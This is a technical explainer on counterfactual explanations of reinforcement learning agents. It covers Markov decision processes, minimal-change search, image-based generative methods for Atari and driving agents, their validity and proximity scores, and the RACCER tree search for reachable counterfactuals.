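# Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning agents and their use on physical robots

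## What is a counterfactual explanation of a reinforcement learning agent?

A counterfactual explanation explains a system's decision by describing the smallest change to the situation that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the same applicant on £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, as part of an argument about European data protection law. It appealed to them because the applicant learns something useful without having to understand how the software works.

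Computer scientists have since tried to explain reinforcement learning agents in the same way, mostly agents that play video games or move around small simulated worlds. Such an agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. People may therefore want to know what would have made the agent decide differently, or what would have made the task end differently. When the agent controls a physical robot, anyone with a copy of the software can investigate the first question without the robot, but answering the second requires running the robot or a good model of it.

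### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that is high when things go well. The usual formal description of this is a Markov decision process, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) use in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that set out the problem of explaining agents with counterfactuals. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state after the agent acts, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the outcome of an action is partly random, the transition function gives a probability for each possible next state.

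The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The quantity it maximises is the return, which from time t onwards is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

If a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its dock three steps from now, and no reward before that, its return with a discount factor γ of 0.9 is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A lower γ makes the agent give less weight to later rewards.

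The agent learns a policy, usually written π, which is a function that turns its input into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each input, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state. In deep reinforcement learning, people want explanations because the policy is a neural network, with no written rules to read.

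The state is the true condition of the agent and its surroundings, and the observation is what the sensors report of it. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use an extended version of the formal model for agents that receive only partial information about the state. In chess the two are the same because the whole board is visible. A robot has only observations. Its camera captures only the near side of a box, and its range sensor measures distance with some error. In much of the literature on explanations, "state" means whatever the policy takes as input, which does little harm in a video game but can mislead when the agent is a robot.

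### Finding the smallest change

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with one forward-pointing range sensor. Its policy is to stop when the sensor reads under 0.50 m and to drive on otherwise. The sensor reads 0.60 m, the robot drives on, and somebody asks why it did not stop. The counterfactual explanation is "I would have stopped had the obstacle been just over 0.10 m closer." The factual state is the one with the obstacle at 0.60 m, and the counterfactual state is the altered version in which the robot stops. The obstacle has to be more than 0.10 m closer because the robot still drives at exactly 0.50 m. If the sensor reports whole centimetres, the nearest reading that triggers a stop is 0.49 m.

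With a rule this short, anyone can read off the answer. With a neural network one has to search for it. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives a definition for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and it carries over to agents once the policy takes the classifier's place:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to π(x′) ≠ π(x)

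x is the input the agent received, x′ is the altered version, and d measures the distance between them. If the person asks about a particular alternative action a′, the condition becomes π(x′) = a′. Freiesleben points out that there can be more than one answer. For example, a robot with two range sensors, both reading 0.60 m and each able to trigger the stop, has two equally close counterfactuals.

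The condition "picks another action" is awkward for a search algorithm, which works better with a quantity it can reduce bit by bit. Wachter and colleagues therefore turned it into a penalty:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the model's output f(x′) departs from the desired output y′, and the second grows as x′ departs from the original. λ sets the balance between them. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations. For an agent with a few possible actions, f could be the probability that the policy gives to the desired action, with y′ set to 1.

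The choice of d strongly affects the explanation, as one of their experiments shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features: earlier grade average, entrance exam score, and race, coded as 0 or 1. Then they searched for the smallest change, as measured by d, that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They got sensible answers by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the absolute values, a measure that tends to leave most features unchanged. The first student's explanation then changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34. The explanations for the two black students included a change of race, which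 exposed a bias in the network.

The same difficulty arises with robots, where the quantities being compared have different physical units. The mathematics does not determine how many degrees at the elbow should count as much as a centimetre of distance to the table, and a different conversion can produce a different "smallest" change.

### What makes a good counterfactual

Since many altered inputs will change a decision, researchers need grounds for preferring one over another. Four criteria recur throughout the literature.

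- **Validity** is whether the altered input really produces the different decision or outcome. For the corridor robot one feeds 0.49 m to the policy and checks that it returns "stop".
- **Proximity** is how small the change is, by whatever distance one has chosen.
- **Sparsity** is how few features the change touches. Shifting seven joint angles by a hair each may score well on proximity and badly on sparsity, and people find a change to one feature easier to take in.
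- **Plausibility** is whether the altered state could occur in the task and obeys its physical constraints.

A counterfactual that sets a person's race to 0.3 is clearly implausible. Others fail less obviously because of how their features combine. Gajcin and Dusparic repeat an example in which a system advises someone to get a master's degree without getting older. Other people of that age have the degree, but this person can't earn it without aging. A similar failure for a robot would be a counterfactual in which the obstacle is nearer in the camera image but the range reading hasn't changed.

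The penalty of Wachter and colleagues has terms only for validity and proximity. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that it can therefore produce unrealistic inputs or change many features, and most later methods for classifiers add terms or restrictions to prevent this. Their survey also lists criteria for explanations that people want to act on: the explanation should not alter features that nobody can change, and ideally it should include a sequence of steps that leads to the counterfactual.

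### A different decision or a different outcome

The explanation of the corridor robot is about a change in the robot's decision. To check it, we give the policy a different number and see which action it returns. This takes one function evaluation and doesn't require a corridor. Wachter and colleagues made a related point about loans. Their counterfactual statements describe only what the decision-maker believes, which may not match reality, so we can correctly say that a higher income would have changed the loan decision without knowing how income affects repayment.

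Now suppose the robot does brake at 0.49 m, slides on a wet floor and hits the obstacle. A lower speed, a dry floor or a threshold of 0.70 m might have prevented the collision. These are claims about a change of outcome, and querying the policy cannot confirm them because the outcome depends on brakes, tyres and friction. Someone has to run the altered situation on the robot or in a model that includes those factors. One successful run may have been luck, so one can ask how often the robot would have avoided the obstacle from the altered state. A stricter question is what would have happened on that very run, with the same patch of water and the same wheel slip.

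Authors use "counterfactual" for both kinds of claim. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts earlier work, which looked for changes to the state that would alter the agent's action, with its own search for alternative actions that would have led to a better result. *ACTER* (2024) also looks for alternative actions. In its user study, people saw a car crash and had to say which action would have prevented it. Saulières separates the two literatures by what they produce, which is either counterfactual states that explain a single action or counterfactual sequences that explain a stretch of behaviour.

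*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) defines an "outcome" as any function of the state. Its examples include the agent's choice of action and a low reward, and it then uses the choice of action in its own work. The definition is consistent, but a reader who sees "the outcome changed" has to check which function the paper used before concluding anything about what would have happened in the world.

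### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

The search used to find counterfactuals for a classifier can also be applied to an agent, because a policy maps a state to an action much as a classifier maps features to a label. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge this similarity and note that the first methods for agents relied on it. But they argue that relying on it isn't enough, and their first example is a chess program.

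In one example, a method designed for classifiers was given a board position and used to find one in which the best move would be from c4 to c8. It returned a board that looked very much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. For an agent, then, one wants to know not only how similar the two states' features are but also how reachable the counterfactual state is, meaning how easily the agent could get there from the factual state by its own actions. In the AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin warned that methods that ignore reachability could mislead people by presenting situations that are similar but out of reach.

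How much it matters that the board is unreachable seems to depend on what the explanation is for. The explanation can still be a valid statement about the policy, because the program would play that move if shown that position. A developer looking for faults may find this useful, but it is no use as advice to a player. The corridor robot does not have this problem, because it reaches the counterfactual reading by driving another 0.11 m.

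Randomness also weakens advice. Gajcin and Dusparic compare the agent to a loan applicant who follows last year's recommendation and finds that the bank has moved its threshold. The results of an agent's actions can also depend on chance, so a short path to the counterfactual state may be less useful than a longer, more reliable one. In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gajcin settled on five requirements for counterfactual explanations of agents: validity, reachability, recency, plausibility and certainty of outcome. Proximity, in the sense of similar features, is no longer a separate requirement, and distance in time steps has largely replaced it.

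An agent's action can also have causes in the past. In an example from the survey, an agent in a grid of squares has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The best explanation of why it moved right might be that it had picked up the blue key earlier. But if the state records which key the agent holds, the policy doesn't need the history, and a counterfactual can change the key to red like any other feature. Picking up the blue key then explains how the agent reached that state, rather than why it moved right from there. The case for considering past events is stronger when the agent sees only part of its situation and its policy uses a memory of earlier observations. A search that changes only the latest observation will then miss the influence of the earlier ones.

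Gajcin and Dusparic also consider what could be changed besides features. They take their list of causes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021), which adapts a psychological model of how people explain behaviour. The examples below follow Gajcin and Dusparic's survey, except for the corridor robot and the wording of the last row.

| What one changes | Example of an explanation |
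|---|---|
| Features of the state | Had the sensor read 0.49 m, the robot would have stopped. |
| Goal | Had the taxi been delivering its present passenger and not fetching another, it would have taken the shorter route. |
| Objective (a preference among several aims) | Had the car preferred safety to speed, it would have slowed down. |
| Outside event | Had nothing blocked the shorter road, the car would have taken it. |
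| Expectation (a social convention, law or ethical rule) | Had the convention been to keep left, the robot would have passed on the other side. |

Counterfactual explanations also differ in what they explain. A passenger is much more likely to ask why a car chose this road than why it turned its wheel by two degrees. The survey therefore combines each of the five causes with each of three things to explain (a single action, a plan or a whole policy), which gives fifteen kinds of counterfactual.

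Some of these possible questions are much harder to test than others. If the policy takes the goal as an input, one can change the goal and query the policy again, as with a sensor reading. Often, though, the goal or the preference for speed was expressed only in the rewards used for training. "Had the car preferred safety" then refers to a different policy that would have to be trained, and two training runs might well produce policies that act differently. The survey's version of the car example also includes the claim that slowing down would have avoided the accident, which needs separate evidence because it concerns the outcome.

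A last obstacle is ensuring that counterfactuals are plausible. A classifier has a training set that shows what realistic inputs look like, and many methods search this set or measure distance from it. An agent learns from its own experience and has no such set. The obvious substitute is to run the policy and record the states it visits. Gajcin and Dusparic consider this reasonable when only features change, but point out that it fails for changes of goal, since an agent that pursues one goal will seldom visit the states in which it would be pursuing another. The substitute is also limited for studying safety, because a competent policy rarely visits dangerous states and a search of the recorded states will therefore find few of them.

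### Saliency maps, adversarial examples and semifactuals

Three other things are easily confused with counterfactual explanations. The first is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that the agent receives. It marks the regions that matter most to the decision. One way to find them is to blur each region in turn and measure how much the policy's output changes. The map doesn't show what would have to be different in those regions to change the decision. For the corridor robot, a comparable score would identify the range reading as important but wouldn't give the 0.50 m.

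People nevertheless draw many conclusions about agents from these maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlights the area around a gap in the wall, and observers had concluded that the agent aims for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall so that the gap was on the other side, the same pattern of highlights did not appear around the new gap. This counts against the idea that the agent had learned to aim at gaps in general.

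An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a model, such as a picture of a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle. The same optimisation produces adversarial examples and counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also treat the two as formally equivalent, and attribute the difference to whether the altered features mean anything to people. Freiesleben disagrees, on the grounds that an adversarial example must involve a mistake by the model and a counterfactual need not. This argument seems decisive as far as definitions go. A classifier that is never wrong would still have counterfactuals, because a slightly different 3 may really be a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples.

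Calling an agent's input adversarial requires a standard for what the right action would have been. If changing a few pixels makes the robot halt in an empty corridor, the changed input is adversarial by any reasonable standard. It may also be the closest input to the original at which the decision changes. In that case it is a valid counterfactual, but people learn from it about a defect in the policy and very little about obstacles.

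Unlike a counterfactual, a semifactual describes a change that would have made no difference. For the corridor robot, one semifactual is "Even if the obstacle had been 0.09 m closer, I would still have driven on", because the resulting distance of 0.51 m is still above the threshold. Gajcin and colleagues, who developed the first algorithms that generate semifactuals for reinforcement learning agents, count a semifactual as valid when the policy picks the same action in the original and changed states. Semifactuals show how much conditions could change without affecting the result. For example, a farmer might learn that the harvest would have been just as large with less fertiliser.

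### How far the work had got

Counterfactual states make up a very small part of research on explaining agents. In a survey first posted in 2025 and covering papers up to 2024, Saulières places 238 papers directly within the field. Of these, 90 explain single actions, and 54 of those 90 do so by showing which features mattered. Of the 54, 32 use saliency maps and five use counterfactual states. Three of the five generate altered images with a pair of competing neural networks, one applies predefined changes, and one looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the altered state.

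The count leaves out everything since 2024 and the separate literature on counterfactual sequences, so it understates the interest in the subject. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes applications of these methods as confined to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. That is a little too strict, because Gajcin also tested hers in more demanding simulations of highway driving, a farm and a bike-sharing scheme. The bike-sharing simulation was large, and her methods struggled with the number of available actions.

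## How is the smallest change found in an image that the agent sees?

The corridor robot's policy took a single number as input. An agent that plays Atari games, old console games used as a standard test in research, usually receives the last four frames in grey, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The definition of a counterfactual stays the same, but when a program searches the pixels directly, the nearest input that changes the action is usually an adversarial example that looks identical to the original.

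### Why changing the pixels directly gives noise

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that an agent would turn left if a ghost were somewhere else. Moving a ghost of 50 pixels means erasing it in one place and drawing it in another, which changes 100 pixels in each frame and 400 across all four frames. If each of them goes from black to white or back, the squared distance is 400. Shifting all 28,224 values by 0.01 gives a squared distance of only 2.8. That shift is invisible, but it can change the decision if each value moves in the direction that favours turning left, because the network adds up thousands of small effects. A search that minimises distance will therefore return invisible noise instead of an image in which the ghost has moved.

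Atari policies are very vulnerable to small changes in their input images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that such changes sharply lowered scores on four games for agents trained with each of three learning algorithms. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), changing 0.01% of the input, or about three numbers out of 28,224, was enough to degrade all four policies tested in Breakout.

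*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem with an intended baseline, an existing technique for explaining classifiers. When the researchers applied it to the pixels of Atari frames, it returned either the original frame or one covered in "snow", across a wide range of settings.

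The usual remedy is to search for a change to the input of a generative model instead of searching among the pixels. A generative model is a neural network that learns from example images to produce new ones of the same kind. Many such models produce each image from a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes its method for image classifiers as something like an adversarial attack on the latent vector instead of the pixels. A small change to this vector might move or remove a ghost, and a model trained only on game frames will seldom produce faint noise.

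### Taking the action out of the picture

Olson and colleagues built the first method of this kind for reinforcement learning agents. It takes a trained agent and divides its network into two parts. The first part, A, turns the frames into a list of 256 numbers, z, and the second part, π, turns z into a probability for each action. They let the agent play for 25 million steps, replacing about one action in five with a random one for variety, and recorded each frame and the agent's action probabilities. They found that a tenth of this data was enough for meaningful results.

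An encoder, E, learns to compress a frame s to 16 numbers, and a generator, G, learns to redraw the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities. Changing the probabilities while keeping E(s) fixed should then produce the same scene with whatever differences go with the new action. With only this training, though, G did not use the probabilities, because E(s) already contained enough information to redraw the frame.

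The team therefore had to remove from E(s) any information that reveals the agent's action. They added a discriminator, a network that learns to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and trained the encoder to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The idea comes from earlier work on photographs, in which a network encoded a flower's shape and background but not its colour, so that people could add another colour later. Here the encoder leaves out the action instead of the colour. A weight, λ, sets how strongly training removes the action information. When λ was low, the counterfactual frames hardly differed from the originals, and when it was high, they were distorted. The team set λ to 50 for most agents.

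It remains to choose the new action probabilities. Simply giving the desired action a probability of 1 can produce poor pictures, because the agent's real outputs seldom look like that. Olson and colleagues instead trained a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses z to 128 numbers and expands it again. Its training keeps similar internal states close together and leaves few "holes", meaning points that decode to nothing sensible. The search for the smallest change takes place in this space:

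minimise over z_w: ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

E_w is the compressing network and D_w is the expanding network. The first term keeps the new point z_w close to the agent's actual internal state, and the second falls as the probability of the desired action a′ rises. After gradient descent finds z_w, D_w and π convert it into action probabilities, and the generator produces the counterfactual frame from those probabilities and the original E(s). "Smallest" therefore refers to distance within the agent's internal representation, not the number of pixels that change.

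The team showed results for Q\*bert, Seaquest, Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and recolours its cubes. According to one counterfactual, the agent would have hopped up and to the left if the cube to its upper right had already been yellow. A Seaquest frame was less convincing because it contained two of the player's submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots also sometimes disappeared. A shot covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the training error, while tiny errors across the background add up. Ignoring errors of up to two brightness levels out of 255 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

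A deeper weakness is that the search tests only π, the second half of the agent. It finds an internal state from which π picks a′, and the generator draws a frame to match, but the method never feeds that frame back to the agent to see what it does. Olson and colleagues reported no validity score. They considered the agent's probability for the new action a misleading measure, because it can be high for frames changed only by imperceptible noise and for frames that are obviously fake. They relied instead on people's judgements, including ratings of realism, which averaged 4.0 out of 6 for generated frames and 5.0 for real ones.

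Searching recorded play for the nearest state in which the agent chose a different action avoids fake frames. Olson and colleagues tried this as a comparison, using 25 million frames. Some of the frames they found were very far from the original, for example because the game had just restarted.

### Translating a state from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method. It sorts recorded states into groups by the action the agent chose, so that, for example, one group holds all the states in which the agent went left and another all those in which it went right. It then produces a counterfactual by translating a frame from one group to another. Computer vision already had tools for this, which could turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. The method uses one called StarGAN, which handles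 more than two groups with a single generator.

StarGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. The generator G receives a frame s and the desired action a′. Its training combines three losses:

- The adversarial loss penalises frames that the discriminator can tell from real ones.
- The classification loss, −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), penalises frames that do not look like members of the target group. D_cls is a part of the discriminator that learns to predict the agent's action from a frame.
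- The reconstruction loss, ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, translates the frame to the new action and back to the original action a, and penalises any difference from the starting frame. This discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

The method needs only pairs of frames and actions, not access to the agent's internals. Huber and colleagues collected 400,000 states per agent and cleaned them more carefully than Olson and colleagues had. They left out states in which a random action had replaced the agent's own. For Ms Pac-Man, they also removed duplicates and evened out the number of examples per action, which left between about 41,000 and 277,000 states. For one agent, validity was 59% with cleaning and 45% without it.

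Huber and colleagues tested three agents that play Ms Pac-Man and two that play Space Invaders, and fed the altered frames back to each agent. Their method's validity, the share of altered frames that led to the requested action, was 46–59% for Ms Pac-Man and 53–70% for Space Invaders. The method of Olson and colleagues reached 20–28% and 17–18%. Random choice would match the requested action 20% of the time in Ms Pac-Man, which has five actions, and about 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six, so the older method did hardly better than chance on four of the five agents. Huber and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a check on the finished picture. Their own method has a milder form of the same problem because D_cls only approximates the agent, and this may explain some of its failures.

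The test itself may account for others. The agents expect four consecutive frames, but the generator makes only one, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times. The agent therefore sees a scene where nothing moves, which is unusual during play.

GANterfactual-RL and the older method score almost equally on proximity, which Huber and colleagues define as 1 minus the average change per pixel. GANterfactual-RL scored 0.995–0.998 and the older method scored 0.992–0.995. Most of an Atari frame is background that neither method alters much, so the average hides differences that a person would notice. The methods differ more in the share of pixel values they leave unchanged, which in Ms Pac-Man was 45–73% for GANterfactual-RL and about a third for the older method.

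Saulières reproduces a pair of frames from this work that shows the difference. The agent was moving right, and each frame is meant to show what would have made it move left. In the older method's frame, Ms Pac-Man has vanished, so the explanation is about where a character missing from the frame would go. GANterfactual-RL places her in the left part of the maze, though only part of her is visible. Participants in the user study still complained about visual artefacts from both methods.

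### Narrowing the search

Two later methods by a group at the University of Warwick limit what the search may change. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, search a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of an image. Their simulators can describe a scene in either form. They train a surrogate model, a small network that imitates the agent but takes the list as input. The search of Wachter and colleagues works well on such short inputs, so Samadi and colleagues use it to find the smallest change to the list that alters the surrogate's action. Then they draw the altered scene as an image and give it to the original agent. They count the counterfactual as valid only if the agent's action changes to match the surrogate's.

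This last check is essential because the surrogate is an imperfect copy. In the driving tasks it earned 83–102% of the original agent's reward, but in Pong it earned 29–109%, depending on the agent and the training loss. The experiments also show a trade-off between validity and proximity. For one highway agent, lowering the weight on changing the action from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced the share of altered pixels from 1.9% to 0.4%, but it also reduced validity from 97% to 22%.

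Samadi and colleagues' claim that their framework guarantees plausible counterfactuals seems too strong. Drawing the scene from a list ensures that cars look like cars and that Pong has one paddle per player. But the search minimises only distance and the error in the action, and neither term prevents cars from overlapping or leaving the road. The method also requires an object list and a program that can draw it, which simulators provide and cameras do not.

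For agents with only images, the same group developed a second method, which Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, describe as a GAN guided by saliency maps. The training data consist of frames, the agent's actions and a map for each state, which an existing tool computes from the agent's network. The generator receives the four frames, the map and the desired action, and produces four new frames, so there is no need to copy one. A "fuse" loss discourages changes outside the salient regions:

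‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

Here m is the saliency map, with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The penalty for changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 is a tenth of the penalty for changing one with a saliency of 0. The generator can therefore still alter a region that the map marks as unimportant, but with a larger penalty.

The method also differs from GANterfactual-RL in using the agent itself during training to check whether the new frames lead to the desired action. The generator must also predict the saliency map of the frames it has produced. To test the fuse and prediction losses, the team switched them off in turn for one highway agent. With neither loss, validity was 77% and the generator changed 78% of the pixels. The fuse loss alone cut the share of changed pixels to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. The prediction loss alone raised validity to 95%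 but left the share of changed pixels at 77%. With both losses, validity was 100% and the generator changed 58% of the pixels. Using the real agent as a check was evidently not enough to achieve high validity, since validity without the two losses was close to the 74% that GANterfactual-RL achieved on the same task.

Many of the resulting changes make sense to a driver. To make one agent move to the right lane, the generator put a car in front of it. To make another slow down, it closed off every lane around it. SAFE-RL uses the saliency map only to suggest where to make changes, and the agent's response to the finished frames provides a separate test. This test is useful because saliency may be a poor guide. Atrey and colleagues found little support for the conclusions that people had drawn from such maps.

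### High scores for bad pictures

The Warwick group ran all four methods on three agents, each trained with a different learning algorithm. The table gives the range across the agents. The first figure is validity, and the figure in brackets is the average size of the pixel changes (lower is better).

| Task | Counterfactual states (2021) | GANterfactual-RL (2023) | Policy distillation (2023) | SAFE-RL (2024) |
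|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 81–100% (2.3–13.0) | 74–78% (2.4–3.6) | 87–97% (1.1–1.4) | 99–100% (1.5–1.8) |
| Roundabout | training failed | 28–82% (0.01–0.07) | 61–87% (0.25–0.37) | 60–100% (0.71–0.89) |
| Pong | 71–96% (4.0–5.6) | 66–85% (1.0–1.4) | 76–92% (0.11–0.14) | 94–100% (0.85–1.06) |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% (5.4–8.1) | 30–35% (0.9–1.2) | not tested | 46–57% (0.6–0.8) |
| Ms Pac-Man | 76–100% (16.4–18.2) | 25–41% (3.2–5.7) | not tested | 39–43% (1.5–1.7) |

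The most surprising figures are for the oldest method in Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man. It reached 100% validity for two of the three agents, after doing little better than chance in the tests by Huber and colleagues. The agents and settings were different, but Samadi and colleagues also looked at the images and found that the generator was producing repeated scenes. A generator that has one frame in which the agent always moves left can return that frame for every original and score perfectly on validity. The large pixel changes in the same cells reveal this problem.

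Low proximity figures can also be misleading. In the roundabout task, GANterfactual-RL changed every pixel, by a tiny amount on average, and altered up to 82% of decisions. That pattern resembles the adversarial noise that generative models are supposed to prevent, although the example images also show cars that faded or moved off the road.

The group's criticism of Olson and colleagues is not always fair. The group writes in both papers that users of the older method cannot choose the alternative action, but the method's search takes that action, a′, as an explicit input. The confusion may have arisen because Olson and colleagues used a fixed rule to pick the action in their user study.

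### What newer image generators have changed

These scores come from an older generation of image models. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that GANs are often unstable to train and that autoencoders tend to blur, and describes diffusion models as the new standard for image counterfactuals. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little at a time. To make a counterfactual for a classifier, one steers each step towards the desired class while preserving the structure of the original. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use an idea similar to SAFE-RL's in *MaskDiME*, which confines the changes to the regions that matter to the classifier's decision and runs more than 30 times faster than the baseline it builds on.

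Making an image more realistic does not ensure that the change in it is meaningful. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites several studies that found adversarial examples among the realistic images that a generative model can produce. A changed frame could therefore look exactly like the game but differ from the original only in details that no player would care about.

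In much of the recent work on agents, researchers have switched from searching for the smallest change to choosing a meaningful change and observing what the agent does. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) did this in Seaquest without an image generator, by deleting the regions that an importance map marked. The agent stopped firing and moved down and to the right when a shark was deleted, and it stopped moving up when a diver was deleted. Deletion takes little computation, but it cannot show what the agent would do if an object were somewhere else.

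Diffusion models allow a wider range of edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a detector lists the objects in a front-camera image, a vision-language model proposes at most one edit, and a diffusion editor makes it. The driving planner then runs again with every other input unchanged. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly removes whatever object the model gave as its reason, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians. Such driving models usually learn mostly from recordings of human driving, not from rewards. The edits can show whether a pedestrian affected the plan, but they don't show how small a change would have been enough to alter the plan, because none of these studies searched for the nearest alternative.

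*Look Back* (2026) used a diffusion model to produce counterfactual frames of Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. It used the frames to train an agent rather than to explain one.

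## How can the altered state be one that the agent could reach?

An altered state can look real and differ little from the original, yet be one that the agent could not have reached. In a driving example from *ACTER*, a car has crashed, and two altered states show it safe, one in the lane to its left and the other in the lane to its right. The two changes are equally small, but another vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. Nobody can tell this without looking at what happened before the crash.

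Chance can also make a similar state hard to reach. In Frozen Lake, a standard test task, an agent crosses a small grid in which some squares are icy, and a move from an icy square may leave it where it was. The agent may therefore need several attempts to get between two almost identical states that are one square apart. A very different state can also be close in time. Overnight rain on a simulated farm can change many features in a single time step, and a search that measures distance by features would pass over the resulting state.

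Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) addressed this objection with an algorithm called RACCER ("reachable and certain counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning"). It searches for a sequence of actions instead of an altered state, and the counterfactual is the state that the sequence leads to. The user therefore sees how the agent could reach the counterfactual state as well as the state itself.

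### Three measures of a route

Let x be the factual state, a′ the action that the user asked about, A a sequence of actions, and x′ the state that the agent reaches by carrying out A from x. RACCER scores the sequence on three measures:

reachability: R(x, A) = number of actions in A

fidelity: F(x, A) = 1 − ∏ᵢ softmax(Q(xᵢ, ·))[aᵢ]

stochastic certainty: S(x, A, a′) = 1 − P[π(x′) = a′]

Despite their names, all three are costs, so lower values are better.

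Fidelity concerns whether the agent would plausibly take this route. Q(xᵢ, a) is the agent's estimate of its return if it takes action a in xᵢ, the state it has reached at step i. Softmax turns the estimates for all the actions into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the product treats as the probabilities of the agent's choices. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate why fidelity matters with an agent that must fetch either a red or a blue key before going to a door. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had already collected the red key" may be true, but it is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue key.

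Stochastic certainty matters because the same actions can lead to different states when chance is involved. RACCER estimates it by running the sequence N times from x and counting how often the policy then picks a′:

S ≈ 1 − (number of runs that end with π(x′) = a′) / N

A weighted sum combines the three, with R rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

L(x, A, a′) = αR + βF + γS

Suppose each weight is 1 and the longest permitted sequence has 20 actions. One candidate sequence has two actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and leads to a′ in nine runs out of ten. Its loss is 0.1 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.95. Another has a single action with a probability of 0.1 and leads to a′ in four runs out of ten, so its loss is 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.55. RACCER selects the longer sequence because the agent is more likely to follow it and it leads to a′ more reliably.

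The fidelity formula needs some caution. The agents in these tests always take the action with the highest Q-value, so the true probability of any other action is zero. Softmax instead scores each action by how good the agent considers it, and the score depends on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, softmax gives the better one 0.73. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the agent's preferences unchanged but raise that score above 0.999.

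### Searching a tree of possible futures

RACCER finds good sequences by growing a tree. Each node is a state, each branch is an action, and the root is the state to be explained. One round of the search has four steps:

1. Start at the root and follow branches down to a state that the search has not yet expanded. At each state n on the way, take the action with the highest value of V(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a)). V(n, a) is the average score of the states that action a has led to, N(n) is the number of visits to n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The first term favours promising branches, the second favours neglected ones, and C sets the balance.
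2. Try every available action from the state at the end of the path and add the resulting states to the tree. If an action has a random result, sample from the possible next states.
3. For each new state, run the sequence that leads to it from the root several times and compute L. A low loss counts as a high score.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, so that the next round starts with better averages.

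After 300 rounds, RACCER keeps only the states in which the policy picks a′ and returns the one with the lowest loss. Since the search runs forwards, the explanation is about what the agent will do. For the corridor robot, it would be "I will stop once I have driven another 0.11 m". Psychologists call this kind of statement a prefactual.

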